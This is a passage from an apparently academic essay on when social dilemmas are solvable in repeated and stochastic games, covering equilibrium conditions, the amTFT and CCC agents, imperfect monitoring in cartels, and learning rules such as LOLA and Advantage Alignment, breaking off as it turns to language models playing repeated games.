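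The repeated prisoner's dilemma is unsolvable if players see only its single state, but solvable at a discount factor δ ≥ 1/2 if they remember the last period or can see a lamp that records defections. Solvability therefore depends on the class of policies, the state description and the discount factor, as well as the game's rewards.

Manea's slides prove that if players in a repeated game observe a shared random draw in each period, the set of equilibrium payoffs, measured as averages per period, never shrinks as the discount factor δ rises. The policies may still need adjusting as players become more patient. Some of the harshest punishments require the punisher to randomize, which she will do only if later rewards make her indifferent between her actions. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) shows that these rewards must be tuned to the exact value of δ. If the same policies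 must work at every sufficiently high δ, players may be unable to push a deviator down to her ordinary minmax payoff.

In a stochastic game, patience can make a dilemma unsolvable. Suppose Row and Column each earn 1 per period from a shared machine, and Row can pay 1 to take it over permanently. From the next period on, she would earn 1.2 and Column would earn nothing. Sharing gives the highest total at every discount factor δ, but Row gains from taking over when 0.2δ/(1 − δ) > 1, or δ > 5/6. If Row is less patient than this, she prefers to share and there is no dilemma, but if she is more patient, she takes the machine and Column cannot deter her.

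### Four kinds of game

We can sort games into four kinds by applying the tests in this table from top to bottom and stopping at the first one a game passes. The examples assume that δ = 0.9 and that the two-state games start in the better state.

| Kind of game | Test | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| **No dilemma** | Some stationary policies that maximize the total from every state are an equilibrium | Stag hunt; the good-state and bad-state game with no choices in the bad state |
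| **Solvable by stationary policies** | Some other stationary equilibrium reaches the highest total from the starting state | The good-state and bad-state game with a poorer prisoner's dilemma in the bad state; Hilbe and colleagues' main game |
| **Solvable only with memory** | Some history-dependent equilibrium reaches it | The repeated prisoner's dilemma, with or without occasional high stakes |
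| **Unsolvable** | No equilibrium reaches it | The one-sided donation described below |

In the second kind, the players never reach the state in which they would defect. This kind matches the October 2017 definition most closely, because the state in which they threaten to defect is part of the game's own description.

The first test uses only stationary policies because Lerer and Peysakhovich define dilemmas that way. If we also allowed memory in the first test, the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a temptation of 7 would move from the third kind to the first.

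Adding a lamp moves the repeated prisoner's dilemma from the third kind to the second without changing any payoff, so the boundary between these two kinds depends on what we count as the state. The boundary between the third and fourth kinds does not, if players can remember everything they have seen and everyone sees every action.

### Dilemmas that no threat can solve

Adding the full history to the state doesn't help agents cooperate if no credible punishment outweighs the gain from defecting. An early version of the paper nevertheless promises agents "capable of solving arbitrary bilateral social dilemmas", and suggests that the full history would supply the information that cooperation needs.

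The prisoner's dilemma with δ below 1/2 is the simplest unsolvable case, because no policy can punish a defector more harshly than permanent defection does. But solvability is all-or-nothing, so an unsolvable dilemma may still allow players to get most of the benefits of cooperation. At δ = 0.4, for example, the players can't sustain mutual cooperation, but they can take turns exploiting each other, with permanent defection as the punishment. Their total payoff is 8.33, compared with 10 for mutual cooperation and 3.33 for mutual defection.

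A known last round also makes the prisoner's dilemma unsolvable, at any δ, because cooperation unravels from the end. The option to attack doesn't help, since nobody would want to carry out an attack in the last round. If the players did believe the threat, then in a two-round game without discounting, each could earn 3 + 1 = 4 by cooperating first and defecting second, and at most 5 − 1 = 4 by defecting first. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, but not a subgame perfect one, and they earn each player less than the 6 from full cooperation because both still defect in the last round.

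More generally, no finite game is solvable in the strict sense if cooperation in its last round is not an equilibrium of that round. Under Benoit and Krishna's theorem, equilibria can bring average payoffs close to the cooperative ones, but not equal to them. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested their agents in games of fixed length but had trained them in games of random length. The agents' view of Coins showed only the positions of players and coins, so an agent could not tell from it which step was the last.

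A defector may also leave before anyone can punish her. Suppose a player who defects on a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma wins a prize of 100 and ends the game, leaving her partner with nothing. Cooperating forever gives the players a higher total than the prize when 6/(1 − δ) > 100, which means δ > 0.94. But each player does at least as well by cooperating as by taking the prize only when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 100, which means δ ≥ 0.97.

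Between 0.94 and 0.97 the game is an unsolvable dilemma, and from 0.97 on it is not a dilemma, because players can safely cooperate unconditionally. Memory makes no difference in either range. A similar limit arises in the proof in *Stochastic Games with General Payoff Functions* (2022), because punishing a player is effective only at histories where her minmax value is not already high. In Hilbe and colleagues' game where the first lone defector profits forever, that profit grows with the players' patience, so the dilemma is unsolvable at every δ.

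In the last case, neither player is tempted to exploit the other. In each period, a giver can give up 1 to provide a receiver with 3, and the receiver has no choices. Giving in every period maximizes the total payoff, at 2 per period, but leaves the giver with −1 per period, when she could guarantee herself 0 by never giving.

An equilibrium must give every player at least her minmax payoff. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994) call this obvious in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, and Modica (2025) proves it for both finite and infinite repetition in *notes for repeated games*. If an equilibrium gave a player less, she could do better by choosing the best reply in each period to what the others were about to do. The giver's minmax payoff is 0, and giving in every period would leave her with less, so no equilibrium at any δ has her do that.

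The giver would give if the receiver could pay her back. Suppose the receiver can pay her an amount p after each gift, and the giver stops giving forever if he fails to pay. She is willing to give if p is at least 1. He is willing to pay if p is no more than δ(3 − p)/(1 − δ), the value of the future gifts he would lose. This simplifies to p ≤ 3δ, so a suitable payment exists when δ ≥ 1/3. The payments divide the total so that both players have a reason to continue, without changing its size.

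### The sum of rewards as the standard

The original donation counts as a social dilemma only because the definition measures cooperation by the sum of the players' rewards. The label seems odd, since the giver has nothing to gain from cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge in their conclusion that using the sum may come "at the cost of distributional considerations", and note that agents could train on a different standard.

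The sum also depends on the units used for each player's rewards. If we double Row's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, her choices stay the same. But mutual cooperation now yields 6 + 3 = 9, while Row defecting on a cooperating Column yields 10 + 0 = 10, so the "cooperative" policies have Row exploiting Column forever. No equilibrium allows this, because Column can get 1 per period by defecting. The change of units has made a dilemma that was solvable at δ ≥ 1/2 unsolvable at every δ. It can also remove a dilemma. If we multiply the giver's payoffs by 4 in the donation game, a gift lowers the giver's payoff by 4 and raises the receiver's by only 3, so the dilemma disappears.

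The standard explains more generally why no threat can solve some infinitely repeated games. By Fudenberg and Maskin's folk theorem, two players who see each other's actions can sustain any feasible payoffs above their minmax payoffs if δ is high enough. Such a game can therefore be unsolvable at every δ only if every outcome with the highest total payoff gives at least one player no more than her minmax payoff. If the standard always gave both players more than their minmax payoffs, none of these games would be unsolvable at every δ, although prizes and other irreversible changes could still make stochastic games unsolvable.

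Instead of the sum of the players' payoffs, we could maximize the payoff of the worse-off player, or the product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. John Nash proposed the product rule, which gives the same answer whatever units we use. But under this rule, enlarging the set of possible payoffs can leave a player worse off. The sum is convenient for training because agents can learn to maximize it by standard methods, and it is reasonable when the players' rewards are comparable, as with coins of equal value.

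### Players who favour different cooperative outcomes

Players who all want to cooperate can still fail if they follow different standards. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study bargaining problems, which are games with several efficient equilibria that the players rank differently. In one of their examples, two players want to go to the same concert:

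| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both players going to Bach gives the highest total payoff, and both going to Stravinsky is best for the worse-off player. Choosing between the two with a coin toss that both players can see gives the highest product of expected payoffs, 3 × 1.5. Both going to Bach is an equilibrium, so the game is not a dilemma under Lerer and Peysakhovich's definition.

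Stastny and his co-authors had tested agents on a repeated version of this game in a working draft from March 2021, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*. They used a variant of Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent, which follows a cooperative policy and punishes its partner for departing from it. Some agents learned to maximize the sum of rewards, and others learned a standard that penalizes inequality. Two sum-maximizing agents trained together averaged 3.97 and 1.01 per period, and two inequality-averse agents averaged 2 each. When a sum-maximizing agent played with an inequality-averse one, both earned 0.

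The draft also covers LOLA, a learning method in which agents account for how changing their own policy affects what their partner learns. LOLA agents had no explicit standard. Pairs trained together averaged 2.69 and 1.34, but pairs from separate training runs averaged only 1.30 and 0.70, because different runs had settled on different equilibria. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, however, agents from separate runs did cooperate.

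Threats can make such disagreements worse. Stastny and colleagues created a version of Coins in which the policies with the highest total reward favour one player. A player who wants a more equal split must occasionally take an extra coin. The sum-maximizing agent classified some of these moves as defections and punished them, although its partner was following a defensible rule.

Reasonable disagreement has limits. In a symmetric game, the same outcome is best by every impartial standard if the players can toss a coin together. Even in an asymmetric game, some equilibria cannot be justified impartially. If the players can earn either 15 and 10 or 1 and 11, the second pair is not better by any impartial standard. Under such a standard, 1 and 11 counts the same as 11 and 1, and both players would do better with 15 and 10 than with 11 and 1.

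To handle the remaining disagreements, Stastny and colleagues let an agent accept several standards. When the agent detects that its partner is following a different standard, it picks again at random from those it accepts. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. In the concert game, coordination failed only between agents that had no standard in common.

But a flexible agent ends up following the standard of a partner that accepts only one. Suppose each player can either insist on her preferred concert or accept both. If both players are flexible, they toss a coin, which gives the first an expected payoff of 3 and the second 1.5. Against a flexible partner, the first player would get 4 by insisting, and the second would get 2. If both insist, they get nothing. These are the incentives of chicken, where each player wants to stand firm if she expects the other to give way. Stastny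 and colleagues conclude that agents face a basic tradeoff, because the flexibility that protects them from failed agreements also lets less flexible partners exploit them.

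## Solving a dilemma as a property of one agent

An equilibrium is a property of a pair of policies. A programmer who builds an agent for a social dilemma usually controls only one of the two, and may know nothing about the partner the agent will meet. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore also use "solve" for something a single agent can do. Taking tit-for-tat as their model, they look for an agent that

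- cooperates first;
- avoids exploitation by a partner that defects;
- returns to cooperation after a breakdown;
- makes cooperating its partner's best choice.

A policy can be part of a cooperative equilibrium and still fail this test, as grim trigger does because it never forgives. One agent can also secure some cooperation in a game where no equilibrium contains any. In a prisoner's dilemma with two rounds and no discounting, players in equilibrium defect twice and earn 2 each. Suppose a programmer commits an agent to cooperating in the first round and copying its partner's first move in the second. A partner who knows this earns 3 + 5 = 8 by cooperating and then defecting, but at most 6 by defecting first. The agent earns 3 rather than 2, so the programmer gains from the commitment, even though a player free to choose would never cooperate in the last round.

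### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

An agent can play tit-for-tat only if it can tell which moves are defections, and moves in Coins or Pong are not labeled that way. A step to the left may be harmless, or it may be the first step toward taking the other player's coin. Lerer and Peysakhovich built an agent called approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), which judges each of its partner's moves by how much the partner stands to gain from it.

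The programmer first trains two pairs of policies by self-play, in which two learners practise against each other. In one round of training, each learner receives only its own reward, which produces the defecting policies. In the other, each receives the sum of both players' rewards, which produces the cooperative policies. The agent then plays as follows:

1. It starts with its cooperative policy.
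2. After each of the partner's moves, it compares that move with the one the cooperative policy would have made. It estimates how much more the partner will earn from the actual move if both players cooperate afterwards, and adds the difference to a running debit.
3. As long as the debit stays below a threshold, the agent keeps cooperating.
4. When the debit crosses the threshold, the agent switches to its defecting policy for k periods, just long enough for the partner to lose more than it gained. It then clears the debit and cooperates again.

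To make the estimate in step 2, the agent can either learn the value of each move in advance or simulate the rest of the game many times with each of the two moves and average the results. Either way, it needs to know the partner's reward function. It has to remember only the debit and the number of punishment periods left.

The punishment is k periods of mutual defection, followed by a return to cooperation. It must be long enough that the partner's loss from it, after discounting, outweighs the debit. This loss is the partner's value from continued cooperation minus its value from the punishment and the cooperation that follows, both measured from the next period. The main text of the paper subtracts these values in the wrong order. Since punishment lowers the partner's value, the printed difference is negative, and no punishment would be long enough. The proof has the correct order.

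### What the theorem requires

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove their theorem for an idealized agent that has exact policies and estimates and punishes any profitable deviation. The partner's best policy against this agent is to cooperate while the agent cooperates and to defect while it punishes. Players who start by cooperating therefore keep cooperating, and players who start in a punishment phase eventually return to cooperation.

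The theorem assumes that cooperative policies are exchangeable, meaning that any cooperative policy for one player works with any cooperative policy for the other. This assumption fails, for example, when two people meet in a narrow corridor. They pass safely if both step to their own left or both to their own right, but they collide if one steps left and the other right. An agent can also fail to respond to such a mismatch. Stastny and colleagues note that in the concert game, amTFT does not treat a partner who insists on the other concert as a defector. The partner gains nothing by insisting, so its debit never grows, and both players keep earning 0.

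The other main assumption is that defecting is the partner's best reply during a punishment, even though the partner knows that cooperation will resume. The defecting policies can be an equilibrium without meeting this condition. For example, two neighbours who expect permanent defection may let a shared road fall apart, but a neighbour who expects cooperation to resume next year has a reason to maintain it. If the partner can do better than defecting during the punishment, it loses less than the agent calculated, and the punishment may be too short to deter the partner from defecting.

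The repeated prisoner's dilemma meets both assumptions. As with the fixed-length punishments described earlier, one round of punishment is too short to deter defection at any δ below 1, but two rounds are enough at δ = 0.9. At that δ, a partner who always cooperates earns 30, while one who defects once earns 30.2 if the punishment lasts one round and 28.58 if it lasts two.

Lerer and Peysakhovich score policies with three measures. The first is what a policy earns with a copy of itself. The second, safety, is what it earns against a defector minus what a defector would earn in its place. The third, the incentive to cooperate, is what its partner earns by always cooperating minus what the partner earns by always defecting. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma at δ = 0.9, the scores are:

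| Policy | With a copy of itself | Safety | Incentive to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 30 | −10 | −20 |
| **Always defect** | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| **Tit-for-tat or grim trigger** | 30 | −1 | 16 |
| **amTFT with one round of punishment** | 30 | −5.3 | −1.1 |
| **amTFT with two rounds of punishment** | 30 | −3.7 | 5.2 |

amTFT with two rounds of punishment is less safe than tit-for-tat because it cooperates again every third round, even with a committed defector. A longer punishment would make it safer but slower to resume cooperation.

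The incentive score compares only two of the partner's possible policies, so a positive score does not prove that cooperation is the partner's best choice. At δ = 0.6, for example, tit-for-tat has a positive score, but its partner does best by alternating between defection and cooperation.

### Why the agent needs a threshold

Suppose two amTFT agents play the prisoner's dilemma with a threshold of zero, and each tracks only the other's debit. One defects by mistake, and the other punishes it for two rounds. The first agent keeps no record of its own mistake, so it treats the punishment as an unprovoked defection and punishes in return. The two fall into a three-round cycle and never return to steady cooperation. Over each cycle, each agent earns 5, 0 and 1 in some order, an average of 2 per round.

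A threshold of 3 prevents this, because a single defection adds only 2 to the debit, but it also lets a partner deliberately defect once without punishment. The programmer has to choose between punishing mistakes and tolerating some exploitation. The theorem doesn't help with this choice because it assumes exact policies.

### Coins, Pong and a learning partner

In the game Coins, two agents move around a small grid where red and blue coins appear. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2, so the total falls by 1. Agents trained on the sum of rewards learned to take only coins of their own colour, while agents trained only on their own rewards took coins of both colours.

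Pairs of amTFT agents averaged 63 points per agent in Coins, compared with 68 for pairs of pure cooperators. They gave up about 7% of the cooperative payoff in return for protection against defectors.

Cooperation between grim trigger agents collapsed in this game, even though grim trigger may be an equilibrium in theory. Trained policies are approximate, so an agent sometimes makes a move that its partner mistakes for a defection, and under grim trigger one such mistake ends cooperation permanently. If an agent had a 1% chance of misjudging a cooperating partner at each step, cooperation would last 500 steps in fewer than 1% of games.

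Lerer and Peysakhovich also used a version of the Atari game Pong in which a player who scores gets 1 point and the other player loses 2. Their combined score is highest if nobody ever scores. Agents trained to maximize the sum of both players' rewards learned to hit the ball gently back and forth, while selfish agents tried to win every point.

Another experiment kept one agent's policy fixed while a selfish partner learned by trial and error. The learner came to exploit a pure cooperator but to cooperate with amTFT. This is better evidence than a positive incentive score, because the learner could have discovered profitable policies between full cooperation and full defection. It also shows that amTFT punished defections soon enough for a learner to connect the punishment with the defection.

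### When the partner cannot repay directly

Tit-for-tat requires that the player who receives help can return it. Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning*, tested a case where the recipient cannot. In their game, four agents collect coins, each in its own room. When any agent collects a coin, the agent of that coin's colour gains 2, and the collector loses 1 if it is a different colour. In the bilateral version, the agents form two pairs, and each agent finds its partner's coins. In the circular version, the first agent finds only the second's coins, the second only the third's, the third only the fourth's, and the fourth only the first's.

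An agent similar to amTFT worked well in pairs but failed in the circle. The table gives the group's total reward per 100 steps.

| Agents | Bilateral | Circular |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| **Ordinary tit-for-tat** | 64.1 | 5.8 |
| **Tit-for-tat on a graph** | 67.1 | 65.3 |
| **Unconditional cooperators** | 67.8 | 67.8 |

In the circle, an agent cannot help the agent that helps it, so it looks like a defector to its helper. The graph version records who helps whom and searches for closed circles of cooperation. An agent can then make its help to one neighbour depend on the help it receives from another.

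The repair depends on good information about how much each agent is cooperating with the others. When Le Gléau and colleagues gave the agents this information, the incentive to cooperate in the circular game was 14.5 per 100 steps. When the agents had to infer it from one another's moves, the incentive fell to −16.0, so a partner did better by defecting. The group still earned 57.9 in total, so the agents were cooperating, but a defector could have exploited them.

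### Judging a partner by results

An agent that can't see its partner's moves at all can't compute a debit. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, proposed that it should look at its own rewards instead. Their agent, consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC), cooperates while its average reward so far is above a threshold and defects otherwise. The threshold is

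T = (1 − α)ρ_CC + αρ_CD,

where ρ_CC is the agent's long-run average reward when both players cooperate, ρ_CD is its average when it cooperates with a defector, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how lenient the agent is.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that if the partner always cooperates, both players' average rewards approach those of mutual cooperation in the long run. They also prove that if the partner's behaviour keeps the agent's long-run average reward below T, the partner's own long-run average is no higher than it would be under mutual defection.

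Besides exchangeable cooperative policies, the proof requires that the long-run average rewards from any pair of policies not depend on the starting state. This excludes the good-state and bad-state game, where a single defection can lower rewards forever and leave the agent unable to get back above its threshold. The proof also assumes that an agent never lowers its own average reward by sometimes defecting against a cooperator.

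In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with α = 0.1, the threshold is 2.7. If the partner defects in the first round and cooperates from then on, the agent earns 0, then defects and earns 5, for an average of 2.5. Because this is still below the threshold, the agent defects once more, which raises its average to 3.33, and then cooperates again. The partner has earned 5 over the three rounds, instead of the 9 it would have earned from mutual cooperation. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this way of restoring the agent's average "giving flowers to apologize".

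The theorem does not rule out moderate cheating. A partner that defects in slightly less than a tenth of all rounds keeps the agent's average just above 2.7, so the agent never retaliates. The partner averages almost 3.2, more than the 3 it would get by always cooperating. CCC therefore makes full cooperation better for the partner than full defection, but not the partner's best choice. The agent also reacts more slowly as the partner's record of cooperation grows. After 900 rounds of cooperation, the partner could defect 100 times before the agent responded. A smaller α reduces both problems but makes false alarms more likely when rewards are random.

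For games of limited length, the agent uses a threshold that changes over time. It simulates many games between two cooperators and takes a low percentile of its total reward at each step. It then moves this figure slightly towards the average total of a cooperator that plays against a defector. The agent can do these calculations before play begins, so CCC can need much less computation during play than amTFT.

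### Fishery and risky Pong

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested CCC in Fishery, a game in which two agents live on opposite sides of a lake, each a five-by-five grid, and can't see across it. Young fish appear on one side, where they are worth 1, and mature as they swim to the other, where they are worth 3. An agent that spares a young fish gives up 1 so that its partner can gain 3. Agents trained only on their own rewards caught every fish they could, while agents trained on the sum of both agents' rewards left the young fish alone.

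With the tenth percentile and α = 0.05, cooperators who met cooperators mostly stayed above the threshold, and those who met defectors mostly soon fell below it. In 22 matchups, CCC agents kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped letting defectors exploit them. In a tournament of 1,000-step games between agents drawn from 50 trained pairs, CCC also did well with copies of itself and gave partners a reason to cooperate.

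Peysakhovich and Lerer then compared CCC with amTFT in Pong, where both can see everything, using 18 pairs of agents from the earlier experiments. In a second version, "risky Pong", a player who concedes a point loses 20 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, so the average loss is still 2. Each cell in the table gives the score in ordinary Pong first and in risky Pong second.

| Policy | With a copy of itself | Safety | Incentive to cooperate |
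|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 0; −0.7 | −18.4; −23.6 | −12.3; −12.8 |
| **Selfish** | −5.9; −5.8 | 0; 0 | −18.4; −22.6 |
| **CCC** | 0; −0.2 | −4.6; −12.2 | 3.3; −5.7 |
| **amTFT** | −1.6; −3.6 | −5.2; −3.1 | 2.6; 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, CCC scores slightly better than amTFT on all three measures. In risky Pong, however, CCC's partner earns 5.7 more by defecting than by cooperating. A selfish agent scores about 12 points per game against a pure cooperator, and there is a 53% chance that the victim loses nothing on the first six points. Until the first loss, a CCC agent has no evidence that its partner is defecting. amTFT can respond before that loss because it responds to the likely consequences of how the partner plays the ball.

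amTFT also did worse with copies of itself in risky Pong. Its average of −3.6 is more than halfway from full cooperation to the selfish outcome, so it deterred defectors without maintaining much cooperation. Neither agent did well on all three measures.

Judging by results can also be unfair. In an experiment by Cushman and colleagues, one person chose between two dice to decide how to split money with another. One die usually gave an equal split and the other usually didn't. CCC would punish someone who chose the fairer die and had bad luck, while amTFT would respond to the choice of die. Human subjects' responses depended heavily on the result, which suggests that people may also punish bad luck.

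### Punishment when nobody has cheated

Economists had studied hidden actions, which they call imperfect monitoring, in cartels. Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) models firms that agree to restrict output but can't see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls if a firm overproduces but also if demand happens to be weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all return to competitive output for a fixed number of periods and then restrict output again.

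In equilibrium all the firms know that no firm cheats, but they still go through with a price war when demand is weak enough to set one off. If they excused every low price because nobody had cheated, each firm could safely overproduce. Price wars therefore don't show that a cartel is breaking down, although economists had often assumed they did. Green and Porter give an example, with figures close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s, in which price wars happen about once a year and last ten weeks.

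We can do the same calculation for the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the players can't see each other's actions, or their own rewards until much later. They only hear an alarm, which sounds with probability ε if both cooperate and with a higher probability q if one defects. After an alarm, both defect for k periods and then return to cooperation. Let X be the future value that a player loses when the alarm sounds. Defecting gains 2 now and raises the chance of an alarm by q − ε, so cooperation requires

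δ(q − ε)X ≥ 2.

False alarms cost an honest player δεX per period on average. The mildest punishment that still deters defection therefore leaves each player with an average of

3 − 2ε/(q − ε).

The next table assumes δ = 0.9 and a 10% chance of a false alarm. Punishments last a whole number of periods, so the payoffs are slightly below what the formula gives.

| Chance of an alarm after a defection | Shortest sufficient punishment | Average payoff |
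|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 2 periods | 2.71 |
| **50%** | 5 periods | 2.46 |
| **35%** | 13 periods | 2.20 |
| **30%** | none | 1 |

In the last row, even permanent defection after the first alarm doesn't deter a defector. If the alarm were equally likely whether or not anyone defected, players would have no reason to cooperate at any discount factor, even if they remembered every alarm.

The formula depends only on the ratio of q to ε, which measures how strongly an alarm indicates a defection. Suppose the signal is a price. A very low price occurs 2% of the time under cooperation and 20% of the time after a defection. A fairly low price, counting the very low ones, occurs 10% and 40% of the time. Players who punish every fairly low price need 8 periods of punishment and average 2.32, while players who punish only very low prices need 12 periods but average 2.77. Milder punishment over a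 wider range of outcomes is usually less efficient, because the wider range separates good conduct from bad less clearly. David Pearce made this general point in 1992, in a passage quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010).

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, call a set of payoffs self-generating if players can produce each payoff in it by choosing actions today and promising, after every possible signal, a future payoff from the same set. Every payoff in a bounded self-generating set is an equilibrium payoff. They also prove that the promised payoffs can always be extreme points of the set of equilibrium payoffs, a property they call "bang-bang". In a symmetric cartel, this means that after each period the firms either restart the best equilibrium or begin the worst one.

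These models assume that everyone sees the same signal, so all the players know when a punishment starts and ends. The agents in Fishery have no such signal. An agent that defects after an unlucky spell looks to its partner like an ordinary defector, and the partner may respond by defecting too. This can happen even in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, if two CCC agents with α = 0.1 look only at their own rewards. If one defects by mistake in the first or second round, the other retaliates once, both averages fall below 2.7, and both agents defect forever. The theorem doesn't exclude this, because it guarantees cooperation only with a partner that always cooperates. Cooperation survives a single mistake from the third round on, because the agents have earned enough by then.

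## Whether learning agents find cooperative equilibria

Two grim trigger players are in equilibrium in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but agents that start with random policies and improve by trial and error may never learn to play grim trigger. Memory adds cooperative equilibria, but permanent defection is still an equilibrium, so the outcome also depends on how the agents learn and which partners they learn with.

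### Learners that remember and still defect

*Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) studied agents that used Q-learning. A Q-learning agent estimates the long-run reward from each action in each state, called a Q-value, and updates the estimate after every move. All the agents learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat. They had more trouble against another Q-learner, because its behaviour kept changing while they learned. Agents did best with longer histories, longer periods of exploration, and lookup tables instead of recurrent neural networks.

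Fixed partners are easier to learn against, even in large numbers. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Harper, Knight and colleagues trained strategies against more than 170 opponents, none of which was learning at the same time. The trained strategies won standard tournaments against the whole collection.

In an appendix, Lerer and Peysakhovich describe an experiment with two learners under conditions that should favour cooperation. Each agent gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets w and the cooperator gets −1.5w. The agents remember the previous round, each game starts as if both had just cooperated, and each round has a 5% chance of being the last. Each agent learns by policy gradient, repeatedly changing its policy a little in the direction that raises its own expected reward.

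A 5% chance of stopping works like a discount factor of 0.95, so grim trigger is an equilibrium for any w up to 20. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that people find cooperative strategies in experiments with similar parameters, but their agents cooperated reliably only when w was 0.5, a value at which the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

Lerer and Peysakhovich call cooperation the dominant action in that case, but the game is actually a stag hunt, because a player whose partner defects gets 0 by defecting and −0.75 by cooperating. Still, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of a single round when w is 0.5, so the agents could cooperate without any threats. When cooperation did require threats, the agents didn't reliably learn to make them.

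### The pull of mutual defection

A calculation with the usual payoffs and δ = 0.9 shows why. Suppose Row and Column both start learning with policies that cooperate half the time, whatever happened in earlier rounds. If Row cooperates instead of defecting in one round, she loses 1.5 on average in that round. She can recover the loss only if her move makes Column more likely to cooperate in the next round. Column's cooperation raises Row's payoff by 3 if she cooperates and by 4 if she defects, or by 3.5 on average.

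If Column responds only to Row's last move, cooperating is at least as good for Row as defecting only when 0.9 × 3.5 × d ≥ 1.5, where d is the difference between Column's chance of cooperating after she cooperates and after she defects. This requires d to be at least 0.48. For example, he could cooperate 74% of the time after she cooperates and 26% of the time after she defects. At the start d is 0, so Row learns to defect, and Column learns to defect from playing against her.

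Neither player has a reason to become more responsive to the other's moves. While Column cooperates at random, Row averages 2.25 whether she copies his last move or tosses a coin. Reciprocity benefits Row only later, by changing what Column learns, and ordinary policy gradient does not account for that effect.

As the players defect more, they experience mutual cooperation less often. If each cooperates independently in a tenth of rounds, both cooperate in only one round in a hundred, so they have little chance to learn how to behave after mutual cooperation or what they would lose by ending it.

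Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that evolution can escape this trap more easily. At δ = 0.9, a tit-for-tat player earns 9 against a defector, only 1 less than another defector would. Against another tit-for-tat player, it earns 30, while a defector would earn 14. A few tit-for-tat mutants can therefore spread through a population of defectors if they meet each other often enough. Two gradient learners have no such mutants because each changes its policy in small steps, and the early steps toward reciprocity don't increase its payoff.

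### Learning that anticipates the partner's learning

The learning rule LOLA, which came up earlier in connection with bargaining, gives an agent credit for changing what its partner learns. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, start from the ordinary rule, which they call naive learning. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two policies and V₁ and V₂ are the players' values, a naive learner makes the update

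θ₁ ← θ₁ + η∇₁V₁,

where η is the step size and ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to θ₁. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise the value it will have after its partner takes one naive learning step of size η′. To a first approximation, this adds a term to the update:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + η∇₁V₁ + ηη′(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The factor ∇₂V₁ measures how changes in the partner's policy affect the agent's value, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how changes in the agent's policy affect the direction in which the partner learns.

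In the example above, Row's naive gradient for responsiveness is zero. But if she becomes more responsive by d, Column's incentive to cooperate rises by 3.15d, and each time he cooperates instead of defecting she gains 3.5 on average. Both effects are positive, so the extra term pushes her toward reciprocity from the start.

Foerster and colleagues ran 50 training runs of each method in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with agents that remembered the previous round. Naive learners mostly ended in mutual defection, while pairs of LOLA agents learned something close to tit-for-tat. A naive learner could also do better by switching to LOLA, but trying to exploit a LOLA agent by anticipating its updates brought no further gain.

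LOLA assumes that the partner is a naive learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. The computation it needs also grows with the square of the number of parameters, so it is impractical for large networks. Other methods treat many of the partner's updates as one long game, but they need partners that learn quickly and a meta-learner that changes slowly.

Advantage Alignment is a cheaper method, which Duque and colleagues used in their climate-investment game. An action's advantage is how much more it earns than the agent's policy would earn on average from the same state. Ordinary policy gradient reinforces an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment replaces that number, for agent 1 in round t, with

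A₁(t) + βδA₂(t) Σₖ﹤ₜ δᵗ⁻ᵏA₁(k),

where A₁ and A₂ are the two agents' advantages and β sets the strength of the new term. The sum measures how well agent 1 has done in earlier rounds, with more weight on recent ones. If it has done well, the new term reinforces actions that help its partner. If it has done badly, the term reinforces actions that hurt its partner.

For example, let β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, and suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 2 for its partner. If the agent's advantage in the only earlier round was 2, the formula gives −1 + 0.45 × 2 × 1.8 = 0.62, so training makes cooperation more likely. If the agent's earlier advantage was −2, the result is −2.62, and training makes cooperation less likely. The rule thus favours reciprocity directly, although the agent still has to learn which actions help or hurt its partner.

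In the climate-investment game, once spending on climate risk was effective enough to create a dilemma, agents trained this way ended with more total wealth than those trained with ordinary policy gradient.

### Language models in repeated dilemmas

A language model that plays a repeated game usually has the earlier rounds in its prompt, so its policy can depend on history without special memory. Its training on human text may also give it some inclination to cooperate. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) tested whether these advantages survive further training on the model's own rewards.

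They used the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 over ten rounds. To stop models from simply recognizing the game, they left out its name and labelled the actions A and B. They also used two negotiation games:

- In Split No-Comm, two agents propose how to divide hats, books and balls, which they value differently. Both know all the values.
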